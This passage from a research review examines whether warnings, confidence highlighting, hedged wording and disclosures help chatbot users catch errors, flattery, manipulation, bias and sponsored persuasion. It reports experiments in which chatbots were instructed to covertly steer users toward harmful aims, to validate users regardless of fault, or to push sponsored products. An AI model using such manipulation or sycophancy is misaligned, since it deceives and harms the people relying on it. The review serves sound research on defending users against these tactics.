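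The wording of the warnings is a more promising explanation for the different results. The two studies with clear null results used ChatGPT's current notice. The warning in the accuracy-rating experiment listed the kinds of fact that might be wrong, and some of the tutor's disclaimers told students to verify the information for their own problem. These studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred wording that told them to "double-check for accuracy" or "verify results". These preferences don't show how people act after reading a warning.

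More detailed warnings can change attitudes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of AI in an experiment on health information with 500 people. Participants couldn't skip the cards quickly and had to rate how important each one was. The cards lowered trust in AI by a little under half a standard deviation, and versions written about health lowered it further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Compared with the generic disclaimer, they raised confidence among people who knew more about AI but lowered it among those less inclined to think analytically.

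Every participant in that experiment saw at least a disclaimer, so it can't show whether a generic disclaimer works. It also measured attitudes towards AI, not whether people caught errors. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on a set of studies, reports that brief explanations given in advance reliably make misinformation seem less credible, while the effects of labels vary widely. The same caution applies to this more hopeful conclusion. Spearing and colleagues also gave their explanations in advance, and found that lower trust in AI did not reliably protect people from a particular misleading text.

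Describing where a system tends to fail may work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. For example, a bank could tell customers that its chatbot often gives out-of-date interest rates but is reliable about opening hours. Customers would then know which answers to check first, though not whether a particular answer was wrong.

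The effect of seeing a warning repeatedly over a long period remains largely untested. Participants in the accuracy-rating experiment saw the warning 18 times, but usually within about 16 minutes. The classroom test covered a single assignment, and Bo and colleagues expect that the effect may wear off. Both favourable results therefore come from people who had only just begun to see the warning, whereas a regular chatbot user may have seen it for years.

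### Whether a standing notice is worth having

The main arguments for a standing notice are that it is easy to add and covers every answer, including those with faults a checker would miss, such as an omitted condition. It also reaches people who don't yet know that chatbots invent facts. A few participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* seem to have learned this only from an example in the survey, and lost much of their trust as a result. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance. The one experiment that measured reactions to true answers found no harm.

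That reassuring finding comes from a single experiment on general questions. In an earlier study of news by van der Meer and colleagues (2023, cited by Nahar and colleagues), warnings about misinformation also reduced trust in authentic news. A disclaimer might even make users trust an AI more. Some of Todkar's participants took it as a sign that the AI was honest and aware of its limits, and one said that it increased their confidence. However, these were individual comments, and the study's ratings don't show that disclaimers raised trust overall.

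In practice, a notice may also lead an organisation to think that it has dealt with the problem. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies often post a disclaimer while advertising the same system as reliable, which encourages customers to assume that someone has already checked its answers. A disclaimer may also offer little legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Neither point concerned an error notice, so the case only suggests that a notice would not have protected the airline.

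The evidence supports keeping the notice and wording it to tell people what to check, but not relying on it to stop them from using wrong answers. A bank that knows its chatbot gets interest rates wrong would help customers more by linking each quoted rate to the current rate table than by warning under every answer that the chatbot makes mistakes.

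## Flags on particular claims

A general warning leaves users to work out which parts of an answer to doubt. A flag marks a particular figure, sentence or message, so they know where to start and have less to check. The difference is large in a long answer. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, used ChatGPT biographies of about 150 words, averaging 34 separate factual claims, about 15 of them false. A reader who took a general warning seriously would have to look up all 34. The imaginary checker from the earlier table, which catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound text, would flag about 12.

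Flags can also mislead in ways that a general warning can't. Readers may discard a true claim because it was flagged, or skip checking a false one because it wasn't. How much flags help therefore depends on whether they mark the right claims, and researchers have often placed them already knowing the right answers.

### Whether flags lead people to check

The clearest evidence that flags prompt checking comes from a car-buying task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two SUVs a delivery business should buy, based on which had more cargo space for its length. Their first experiment had 90 participants and no flags. The last question involved a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, and only 47% of those using an AI search tool answered it correctly, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary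 search engine. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the AI tried a different query.

The second experiment had 120 participants, who all used a tool built on the older GPT-3. They answered two questions that the tool handled well, then one that it was likely to get wrong. A language model assigns a probability to each number it writes, and a low probability is a rough sign that the number is unreliable. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third saw the same red highlighting with the remaining measurements in green.

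| | No flags | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the hard question | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average searches on the hard question | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Average searches per easy question | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Rated reliability of the tool, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Flags doubled the share of correct answers on the hard question, while accuracy on the easy questions was high in all three groups. Flags also led people to check more when they needed to. Among participants with flags who began by asking the tool for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up on the hard question, compared with 5 of 24 on the easy question before it. Without flags, only 2 of the 19 people who began this way followed up on either question. Yazan and colleagues, whose participants had no flags, found no sign that people checked more when the chatbot was wrong.

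Checking took time, and both groups with flags were significantly slower on the hard question than the group without flags. On the easy questions, the red-and-green group was also slightly slower, but the red-only group was not detectably slower.

The improvement in accuracy probably overstates what flags would achieve with an ordinary chatbot. To control where the errors fell, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the hard question. Anyone who saw an answer flagged in red and asked again was therefore likely to get a good answer. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake, as ChatGPT did when the lawyer asked it about cases it had invented. Even in these favourable conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw flags got the hard question wrong.

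There is less evidence on how flags compare with a general warning in the same task. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared ordinary AI advice with three alternatives: advice with a disclaimer, advice with its uncertain parts highlighted and advice that only implied the answer. Participants made numerical estimates and answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. On the estimates, both the disclaimer and the highlighting made people less likely to move almost all the way to the AI's figure. This lower reliance helps only when the figure is wrong. The researchers warn that an approach that works on one task may not work on another.

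### Marking everything or only the doubtful parts

A tool can mark only the text that seems doubtful or colour all the text by confidence. Marking only the doubtful parts leaves the page less cluttered, but users have to guess whether the unmarked text has passed a check. In the car-buying task, adding green for the more confident figures made little difference, since the gap between 53% and 58% amounts to about two people in groups of roughly 40. In pilot tests, schemes with more than two colours worked less well.

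Users may still prefer to see everything marked. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an AI answer and a reliable source on the same screen. In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and about half of the answer was wrong. In the second, the question was about medicine or human resources.

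Participants first saw the answer without marks, then saw six marked versions. Two versions coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, two coloured only the doubtful parts, and two attached a numerical score to each part. In each pair, one version marked whole phrases and the other marked single terms. Participants most liked the version that coloured every phrase.

Participants also rated the marked answer easier to check than the unmarked one in the first experiment (4.74 against 4.29 out of 7). In the second experiment the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant (5.03 against 4.81). Too much detail made checking seem harder. Numerical scores on single terms lowered the rating to 3.57 in the second experiment, and one participant complained that the coloured bubbles made the text difficult to read.

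All six designs raised trust in the first experiment, from 2.63 out of 7 to between 3.21 and 3.62, and five of the six did so in the second. The answers were just as inaccurate with the designs as without them. Participants may have given the AI credit for a feature that exposed its errors, but Do and colleagues didn't ask them to make any decisions, so the experiments don't show whether the extra trust would have helped or harmed them.

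The researchers suggest that the marks brought trust closer to the level the answers warranted. Participants who had initially thought the answer was accurate lost trust when they saw the marks, while the rest gained it. But the group that lost trust contained only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other. People who start with unusually high ratings also tend to give lower ones the next time, whatever they see in between.

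In a field experiment, MIT researchers and the consulting firm Accenture tested different amounts of marking on a realistic work task. The participants, 140 of Accenture's research professionals, had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using output from ChatGPT (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, purple marked text that matched the prompt or other information, and orange marked statements that might be untrue. Prompt material missing from the answer appeared in blue underneath.

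The blue list is unusual because it deals with omissions, which checkers often miss. It compares the answer with the prompt, so it can't reveal an important fact that the user never supplied.

One group saw all three colours, another saw only the marks for errors and omissions, and a third saw none. According to Chakraborty, the full set helped people find more errors and omissions but made the task take longer, while the two-colour version gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, also reports that some added friction improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time needed. The longer times with all three colours suggest that marking correct text slows people down, and the red-and-green group in the car-buying task was also slower. Chakraborty is an executive at Accenture, which developed the tool,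 so an independent test would be useful.

### Highlighting doubtful text or hiding it

If a checker classifies a sentence as false, the application could leave it out. Do and Geyer cite an earlier study of AI-written code, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which some participants asked why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes and felt that the tool shouldn't show them.

To test this idea, Do and Geyer asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists working from an AI-generated biography. Each participant read four biographies in one of five versions. One version highlighted the false parts in orange, and another highlighted the true parts in blue. A third replaced the false parts with "[..]". A fourth made them vague, so that a false "moving to Paris in 1950" would become "moving to another country in the 1950s". The fifth left the biographies unmarked.

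After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

| Version | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia | Trust in the AI, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
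| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Both ways of hiding false text led to significantly better judgments than highlighting it. Neither led to significantly better judgments than leaving the text unmarked, although Do and Geyer conclude that hiding calibrated trust more effectively. Hiding did raise trust significantly above the unmarked version, so the evidence that it increased trust is stronger than the evidence that it improved decisions.

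Participants who saw errors highlighted in orange had the lowest score of any group. This is puzzling because the highlights were always right, so anyone who treated every orange fact as false should have made almost no mistakes. The gap between 66% and 78% may be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 people. The highlights may also have made participants less inclined to check facts, though the drop in visits to Wikipedia was not statistically significant either.

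The amount of marking could also explain why highlights helped in the car-buying task but not here. In the car-buying task, a few red figures stand out after two answers with none. About 43% of the facts in these biographies were false, and with that much orange text, readers have little idea where to start.

The task also suited hiding particularly well. Each statement came from the original biography, and hiding had removed all the false facts and none of the true ones. Participants could therefore get nearly every answer right by accepting a statement if it still appeared in the text and rejecting it if it didn't. Real users usually need the information for something. A journalist who wants to know where the architect moved in 1950 isn't helped by "another country", even though the sentence is true.

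Participants did not rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, but they knew almost nothing about the people described and so were unlikely to notice what was missing. Do and Geyer suggest, as a compromise, letting users see the hidden text by moving the mouse over it. They say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions where a person must check the output.

### Hedged wording in the answer itself

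A developer can have the AI express doubt in its own answer instead of adding colours. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong, and could use any other source.

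For one of these groups, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…", and a third saw no hedges. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that improvement was not statistically significant. The group without AI scored 74.2% and was faster, averaging 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for the group that saw unhedged answers. Because the AI was wrong half the time, anything that made people rely on it less was likely to raise accuracy.

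An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| Participants' correct answers | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer not hedged | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer hedged | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer not hedged | 94.8% | 32.8% |
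| Impersonal group, answer hedged | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A hedge helped people reject wrong answers but also made them reject some right ones. Impersonal wording had a larger effect in both directions. It raised the share of correct decisions by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when the AI was right, compared with 8.4 and 3.0 for first-person wording.

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may also have worked partly as a general warning, making people more cautious even about answers without a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group did better than people in the group that never saw hedges (43.6% against 33.0%). This comparison is only suggestive because the figures come from separate statistical models.

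Hedges also slowed people down a little. When the wording was impersonal, people took 2.23 minutes on hedged answers and 1.84 on the others. The increase with first-person wording, from 2.00 to 2.19 minutes, was not significant. First-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, which may discourage companies from adopting the wording that worked best.

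A hedge at the start of an answer is less precise than a highlight on a particular claim. A customer who reads a hedge before a chatbot's reply about interest rates knows that the reply is doubtful, but not whether to check the rate, the date or the conditions.

### Perfect flags and fallible ones

These experiments differ most in how the researchers decided what to mark.

| Study | How they placed the marks | Used the true answer? | Measured decisions? |
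|---|---|---|---|
| Do and Geyer | Human labels for each fact | Yes | Yes |
| Do and colleagues | Comparison with a correct text | Yes | No |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | The model's own probabilities | No, but they arranged where errors would fall | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | At random | No | Yes |

It is unclear whether the Accenture experiment used a working tool. Stackpole describes one that compared text with databases and public information, but Chakraborty calls it "hypothetical". If the researchers placed the orange marks by hand, the results show how people respond to good flags but not how well the tool produces them.

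Studies with perfect flags show how well a design could work if the checker never made a mistake. This limitation matters most for designs that hide flagged claims. Suppose the imaginary checker processed one of the biographies and the application removed whatever was flagged. About 10 of the 15 false facts would disappear, along with two of the 19 true ones. About 22 facts would remain, and about one in five of them would be false. The reader might trust the tidier text more, as Do and Geyer's participants did. If the application also smoothed over the gaps, the reader couldn't see where facts had been deleted.

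Highlighting makes a checker's mistakes easier to recover from because readers can still see a true fact that was wrongly marked, though they may still disbelieve it. In the car-buying study, red marks rarely appeared on the easy questions, so its results provide little evidence about false alarms.

The hedging experiment provides better evidence on false alarms because half of the right answers carried a hedge. It can also give a rough idea of how accurate a flag needs to be. The imaginary checker flags 160 of 1,000 answers, 70 of them wrong and 90 right. If each flag were a hedge and people reacted as they did in the experiment, first-person hedges would produce about six more correct decisions on the wrong answers and three fewer on the right ones. With impersonal hedges, a gain of about 11 correct decisions on the wrong answers would be offset by a loss of about 11 on the right ones.

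If only a tenth of the answers were wrong and the same 160 hedges were placed at random, about 16 would be on wrong answers. First-person wording would then gain about one correct decision and lose four, and impersonal wording would gain two and lose 17. So hedges that helped when half the answers were wrong could do harm when only a tenth are. The estimates behind these figures are uncertain, and people might pay more attention to hedges they had found reliable.

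Easily obtained signals of uncertainty may not be reliable enough. The probabilities behind the red marks measure how likely the model was to write a particular number, not how likely the number is to be true. Spatharioti and colleagues warn that the two don't always match and that training a model on human preferences can widen the gap. They had to use GPT-3 because OpenAI did not make the probabilities available for GPT-3.5. Do and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Agarwal and colleagues that found no correlation between a model's confidence scores and real programming errors. Language models' unprompted hedges are also a poor guide to whether an answer is right, according to research cited by Kim and colleagues.

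A signal designed around users' needs may work better. Vasconcelos and colleagues studied AI-written code and found that highlighting the code that programmers were predicted to edit was more effective than highlighting based on the model's own probabilities. Checkers that search for evidence are another option, although the DeepMind assistant described earlier still gave the wrong verdict on about one sentence in eight.

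### What people believe about their own checking

People's accounts of how they respond to flags don't always match what they do. In the hedging experiment, participants said that reading the linked sources themselves had informed 64–72% of their answers, depending on the group, but the researchers recorded clicks on those links for only 31–35%. Some participants may have counted reading the links' titles. One wrote that if a title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

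Eleven participants said that the AI's doubt had led them to use the links, but logged clicks did not detectably increase when an answer carried a first-person hedge. People in that group did report searching the internet more often for hedged answers (34% against 23%). The researchers had no record of those searches, so participants may have done extra checking without using the links.

Participants also overestimated how well they understood the AI. On average, they somewhat agreed that they knew what its answers were based on and when those answers might be wrong. But participants who saw no hedges got only a third of the questions right when the AI was wrong, and the hedges shown to the others were placed at random.

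After the Accenture experiment, people in all three groups were equally likely to say they had become more alert to the kinds of mistake AI makes. Chakraborty takes this as evidence that they continued to overestimate their ability to spot errors. It could also mean that people relied on the highlights to find errors without learning what to look for, in which case they might do no better than before once the highlights are removed.

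Ratings of the tool can be just as misleading. In the second car-buying experiment, people without flags rated its reliability 4.1 out of 5, although most of them had accepted a wrong answer. People who saw red marks rated its reliability and the search experience slightly lower, but not significantly. User ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to choose the red marks, even though they doubled accuracy.

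## Warnings about flattery, manipulation and bias

Users can rarely correct flattery, manipulation or bias as easily as a factual error. A customer who learns that a chatbot has quoted the wrong interest rate can replace 5% with 4.5%. But if someone tells a chatbot that they walked out of a friend's wedding after an argument, and it replies that they did the right thing, they have no document to check the reply against. A warning that chatbots flatter users gives them a reason to trust the reply less, but no way to judge how much less, and they may have been right to leave.

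Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate information or good advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an aim hidden from that person. Bias here means a consistent lean towards one side of a question. Any of the three can occur in a text with no false sentences, so a checker that looks for factual errors may miss them.

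Even a perfect reasoner who knows that a chatbot is flattering them can be misled. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Telling this user about the flattery makes a spiral into false belief less common but doesn't prevent it. Two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, continued to spiral after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

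For a simpler example, suppose a chatbot flatters half its users, chosen at random, and gives the others an honest verdict. A user who knows this and starts with an even chance of being right should raise that estimate to two in three when the chatbot agrees. The new estimate allows for the flattery and is correct on average, but half of the users who are wrong will hear agreement and become more confident in their mistake.

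Many users don't notice flattery. In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices debugged machine-learning models with two chatbots, one of which endorsed their misconceptions. They did significantly worse with that one, yet 71% noticed no difference. Users could therefore learn something new from a warning, even if it leaves them unsure what to do.

Warnings may work better when users can see the right answer for themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments in which people used the share of dark or light cells in a tissue sample to judge whether a patient had a disease. Those warned about AI errors adopted less of the AI's bias. They could check the AI's recommendations by looking at the samples, but someone who asks an AI about a quarrel can't check its answer that way.

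### A banner about flattery

For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no banner, and the other three saw one above the chat throughout.

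The shortest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." It resembles the disclosures in recent state legislation, such as California's Senate Bill 243 on companion chatbots. The second banner said that the chatbot was AI and might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each group differed from the group without a banner, in standard deviations. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

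| Outcome | AI disclosure | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
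| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both flattery warnings made participants trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. Neither had a statistically significant effect on how right participants felt they were, or on their willingness to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour.

The paper's title is more definite than these results. The researchers decided before the experiment that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that would matter. The intervals for the effects on feeling in the right include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The estimated effects on that outcome (−0.08 and −0.09) are also close to the effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11), although only the latter was statistically significant. The best-supported null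 result is that the longest banner did not usefully increase willingness to repair the conflict.

Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced them or what share of that influence a banner removed. Ibrahim and colleagues rely on earlier studies for evidence that such a chatbot makes people less willing to make amends than one that doesn't flatter. After the chat, but not before it, they asked participants whether they felt in the right, and they had no independent judgment of who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, in which case a banner that made them doubt themselves would have done harm.

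### Flags on manipulative messages

Smith and colleagues' tool, DISARM, had a much larger effect. Their 488 participants first rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100. They then chose a topic on which their rating and confidence were low, and sent a chatbot seven to ten messages about it. The chatbot had instructions to push them towards a harmful aim without revealing it. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

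Of these participants, 250 saw an ordinary chat window and 238 saw DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, with the kind of pressure in the latest reply identified, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, every reply that used a manipulative tactic had a small tag under it labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.

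When users clicked on a tagged reply, the tool highlighted the relevant phrase and named the tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. It also explained how the tactic might affect the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary, which the tutorial introduced to everyone, listed the tactics and hidden aims found so far.

Participants without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The difference of about 12 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3) is half a standard deviation. However, individual changes varied so widely that many people in the DISARM group probably still moved a long way.

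The DISARM group also rated the chatbot's advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 out of 7) and was less inclined to act on it. But only 4.6% of the group's messages challenged the chatbot's motives, while 40.5% showed no resistance at all, although this count includes messages from before the first notice. People can evidently discount advice without arguing with it, so a study that counted only objections would miss much of the effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that separately records how many manipulative messages participants flag and how often they comply with the AI's steering.

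DISARM took its flags from the chatbot's plan for each reply, rather than detecting manipulation from the chatbot's words. The chatbot made this plan before writing the reply, and the plan specified at most one tactic and one hidden aim. An independent checker would normally have only the conversation.

Smith and colleagues tried to build a checker of that kind and gave up. Two of the researchers and a language model each labelled the same 100 replies. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the researchers agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.49, and the model agreed with them at only 0.01 to 0.11. The moderate agreement between the researchers suggests that the model's weakness is not the only problem, because developers can't easily train or test a checker when careful readers disagree about which replies are manipulative.

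Users can also be unsure whether warnings shown during live conversations are useful. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports on a tool that showed people several kinds of warning as they used AI. They rated warnings about flattery as helpful in 35 of 60 cases (58%), compared with 70% for warnings about possible invented facts and 80% for warnings about overconfidence. With so few ratings, the gap between flattery and invented facts could be due to chance. The tool did not significantly increase users' direct scrutiny of the AI's answers.

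The DISARM experiment did not include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the tool would cause needless distrust. A tool that made people ignore all chatbots would also have reduced the movement towards harmful beliefs. Some participants may have reported less change than they felt, because repeated notices about manipulation gave them a reason not to appear manipulated. The researchers chose statements and harmful aims that had produced large shifts in an earlier study, so there was more influence to prevent than in an ordinary conversation.

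### Bias in writing assistants

A writing assistant can influence people while they appear to be expressing their own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

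Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. When an AI assistant suggested biased sentence completions, users' attitudes moved towards its position. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci points out that people already encounter AI autocomplete in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

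Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after the task, and that "nothing helped". Participants tended not to see the suggestions as biased or to notice that their own views had changed. The magazine describes the warning as being about misinformation, which may partly explain why it failed. A suggestion can favour one side of a debate and still be true, so someone looking for false statements would have no reason to reject it.

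In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of bias, in readers' impressions of the writer. In their main study, British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues and then edited AI-written versions until these reflected their opinions. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated those paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, than the ones people wrote themselves. The writers had said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

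The researchers then tested a pop-up disclaimer with 669 new writers. Depending on the group, the disclaimer described distortions that writers tend to dislike, distortions they tend to welcome, or both. One example was "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme." Writers had to acknowledge the disclaimer before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time. None of the disclaimers changed either figure significantly.

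Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that interventions aimed at users can't stop unwelcome distortions from spreading. That conclusion goes too far, because they tested only general disclaimers. A writer who learns that AI tends to exaggerate still has to work out whether a particular paragraph does, and a shift of four or five points is hard to see in one's own text. A tool could instead mark sentences that go beyond what the writer originally said.

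Some writers may also have understood the warning but chosen not to change their behaviour, accepting the distortion in exchange for clearer prose. When the researchers changed how the AI selected its text, the unwelcome distortions decreased, but writers liked the results less.

### Disclosing a sponsor

A warning about commercial persuasion can identify the products being promoted, because the seller knows which ones they are. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked the sponsored books near the top.

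Another group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book. The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors in the paper, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the labels may have helped somewhat.

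After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the three groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. Only 30–39% of participants had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

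Surprisingly, the disclosure had just as large an effect on people who had seen the labels from the start. They may have overlooked or forgotten the labels. They may also have reacted to learning the full purpose of the experiment, which Salvi and colleagues revealed at the same time. A late disclosure could change the outcome only because participants could still exchange the book for cash.

A participant might have had good reasons to choose a sponsored book, since the researchers assigned sponsorship at random and the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. A disclosure that lowered the rate of sponsored choices reduced the seller's influence, but it did not necessarily lead people to books they liked better.

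### Why the results differ

The flattery banners and DISARM differed in several ways at once:

| | Flattery banners | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Above the chat throughout | A notice after the third reply, then tags on particular replies |
| Content | The chatbot may flatter you | The tactic, how it may affect you and the aim it may serve |
| Type of influence | Agreement with the user's side of a conflict | A push towards a belief that the user doubted |
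| Outcome | Feeling in the right and willingness to make amends | Change in belief after the chat |

Each experiment compared its warnings with no warning, so neither can show which of these differences matters most. Neither experiment tested a plain banner above the DISARM chatbot or message-by-message explanations in the flattering chats. Smith and colleagues also tested the tags, explanations and summary only together.

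A more alarming banner would probably not help much, because adding a sentence about harm did little in the flattery experiment. Marking individual items and revealing the aim may not be enough either, since the book experiment did both and the effect was small at best. However, its labels did not explain how the chatbot was trying to persuade people, and a reader may reasonably want a good book whether or not someone paid to promote it.

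The type of influence may matter more. Someone who learns that a chatbot is pushing them towards a belief can return to what they thought before. DISARM's participants had initially rated the belief the chatbot promoted at about 36 out of 100, so returning to their old view protected them. A flattered person who ignores the chatbot also returns to their old view, but that view may have been that they were in the right. To change their mind, they would need an argument for the other side, which the banner didn't provide.

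Flattery may also work through feelings that a banner doesn't change. None of the banners reduced participants' sense that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for their results, and cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that people may not see a general warning as relevant to them. DISARM's flags pointed to words the chatbot had just used with the user, which fits the second suggestion but doesn't prove it.

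The choice of outcome is unlikely to fully explain the difference between the two experiments' results. A warning might have less effect on apologising to a friend than on moving a slider, because apologising takes more effort. But DISARM also reduced people's stated intention to act on the chatbot's advice by about half a standard deviation. Neither experiment tracked what participants did afterwards.

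### When the chatbot is telling the truth

Telling people which way a chatbot leans may help them decide how to discount its advice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held views on economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Its instructions were to argue for the economists' consensus and not to invent evidence or deceive.

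Before the chat, one group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the political party they opposed. One of these two warnings also described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from that party. A control group saw no warning.

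The control group moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. The group with the stronger partisan warning moved 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the group with the weaker one moved 0.93. Both partisan warnings reduced the chatbot's influence significantly more than the general warning did. People who saw the stronger partisan warning also wrote and argued more. A single warning before a conversation can therefore reduce an AI's influence, although party loyalty may have contributed as much to this effect as information about the chatbot's leaning.

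The lower influence was a drawback in this case because the chatbot was being used to correct mistakes. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken view, 34.4% of the control group reversed their position completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. The researchers told Democrats that the chatbot leaned right and Republicans that the same chatbot leaned left, so the warning gave participants no information about whether its arguments were sound.

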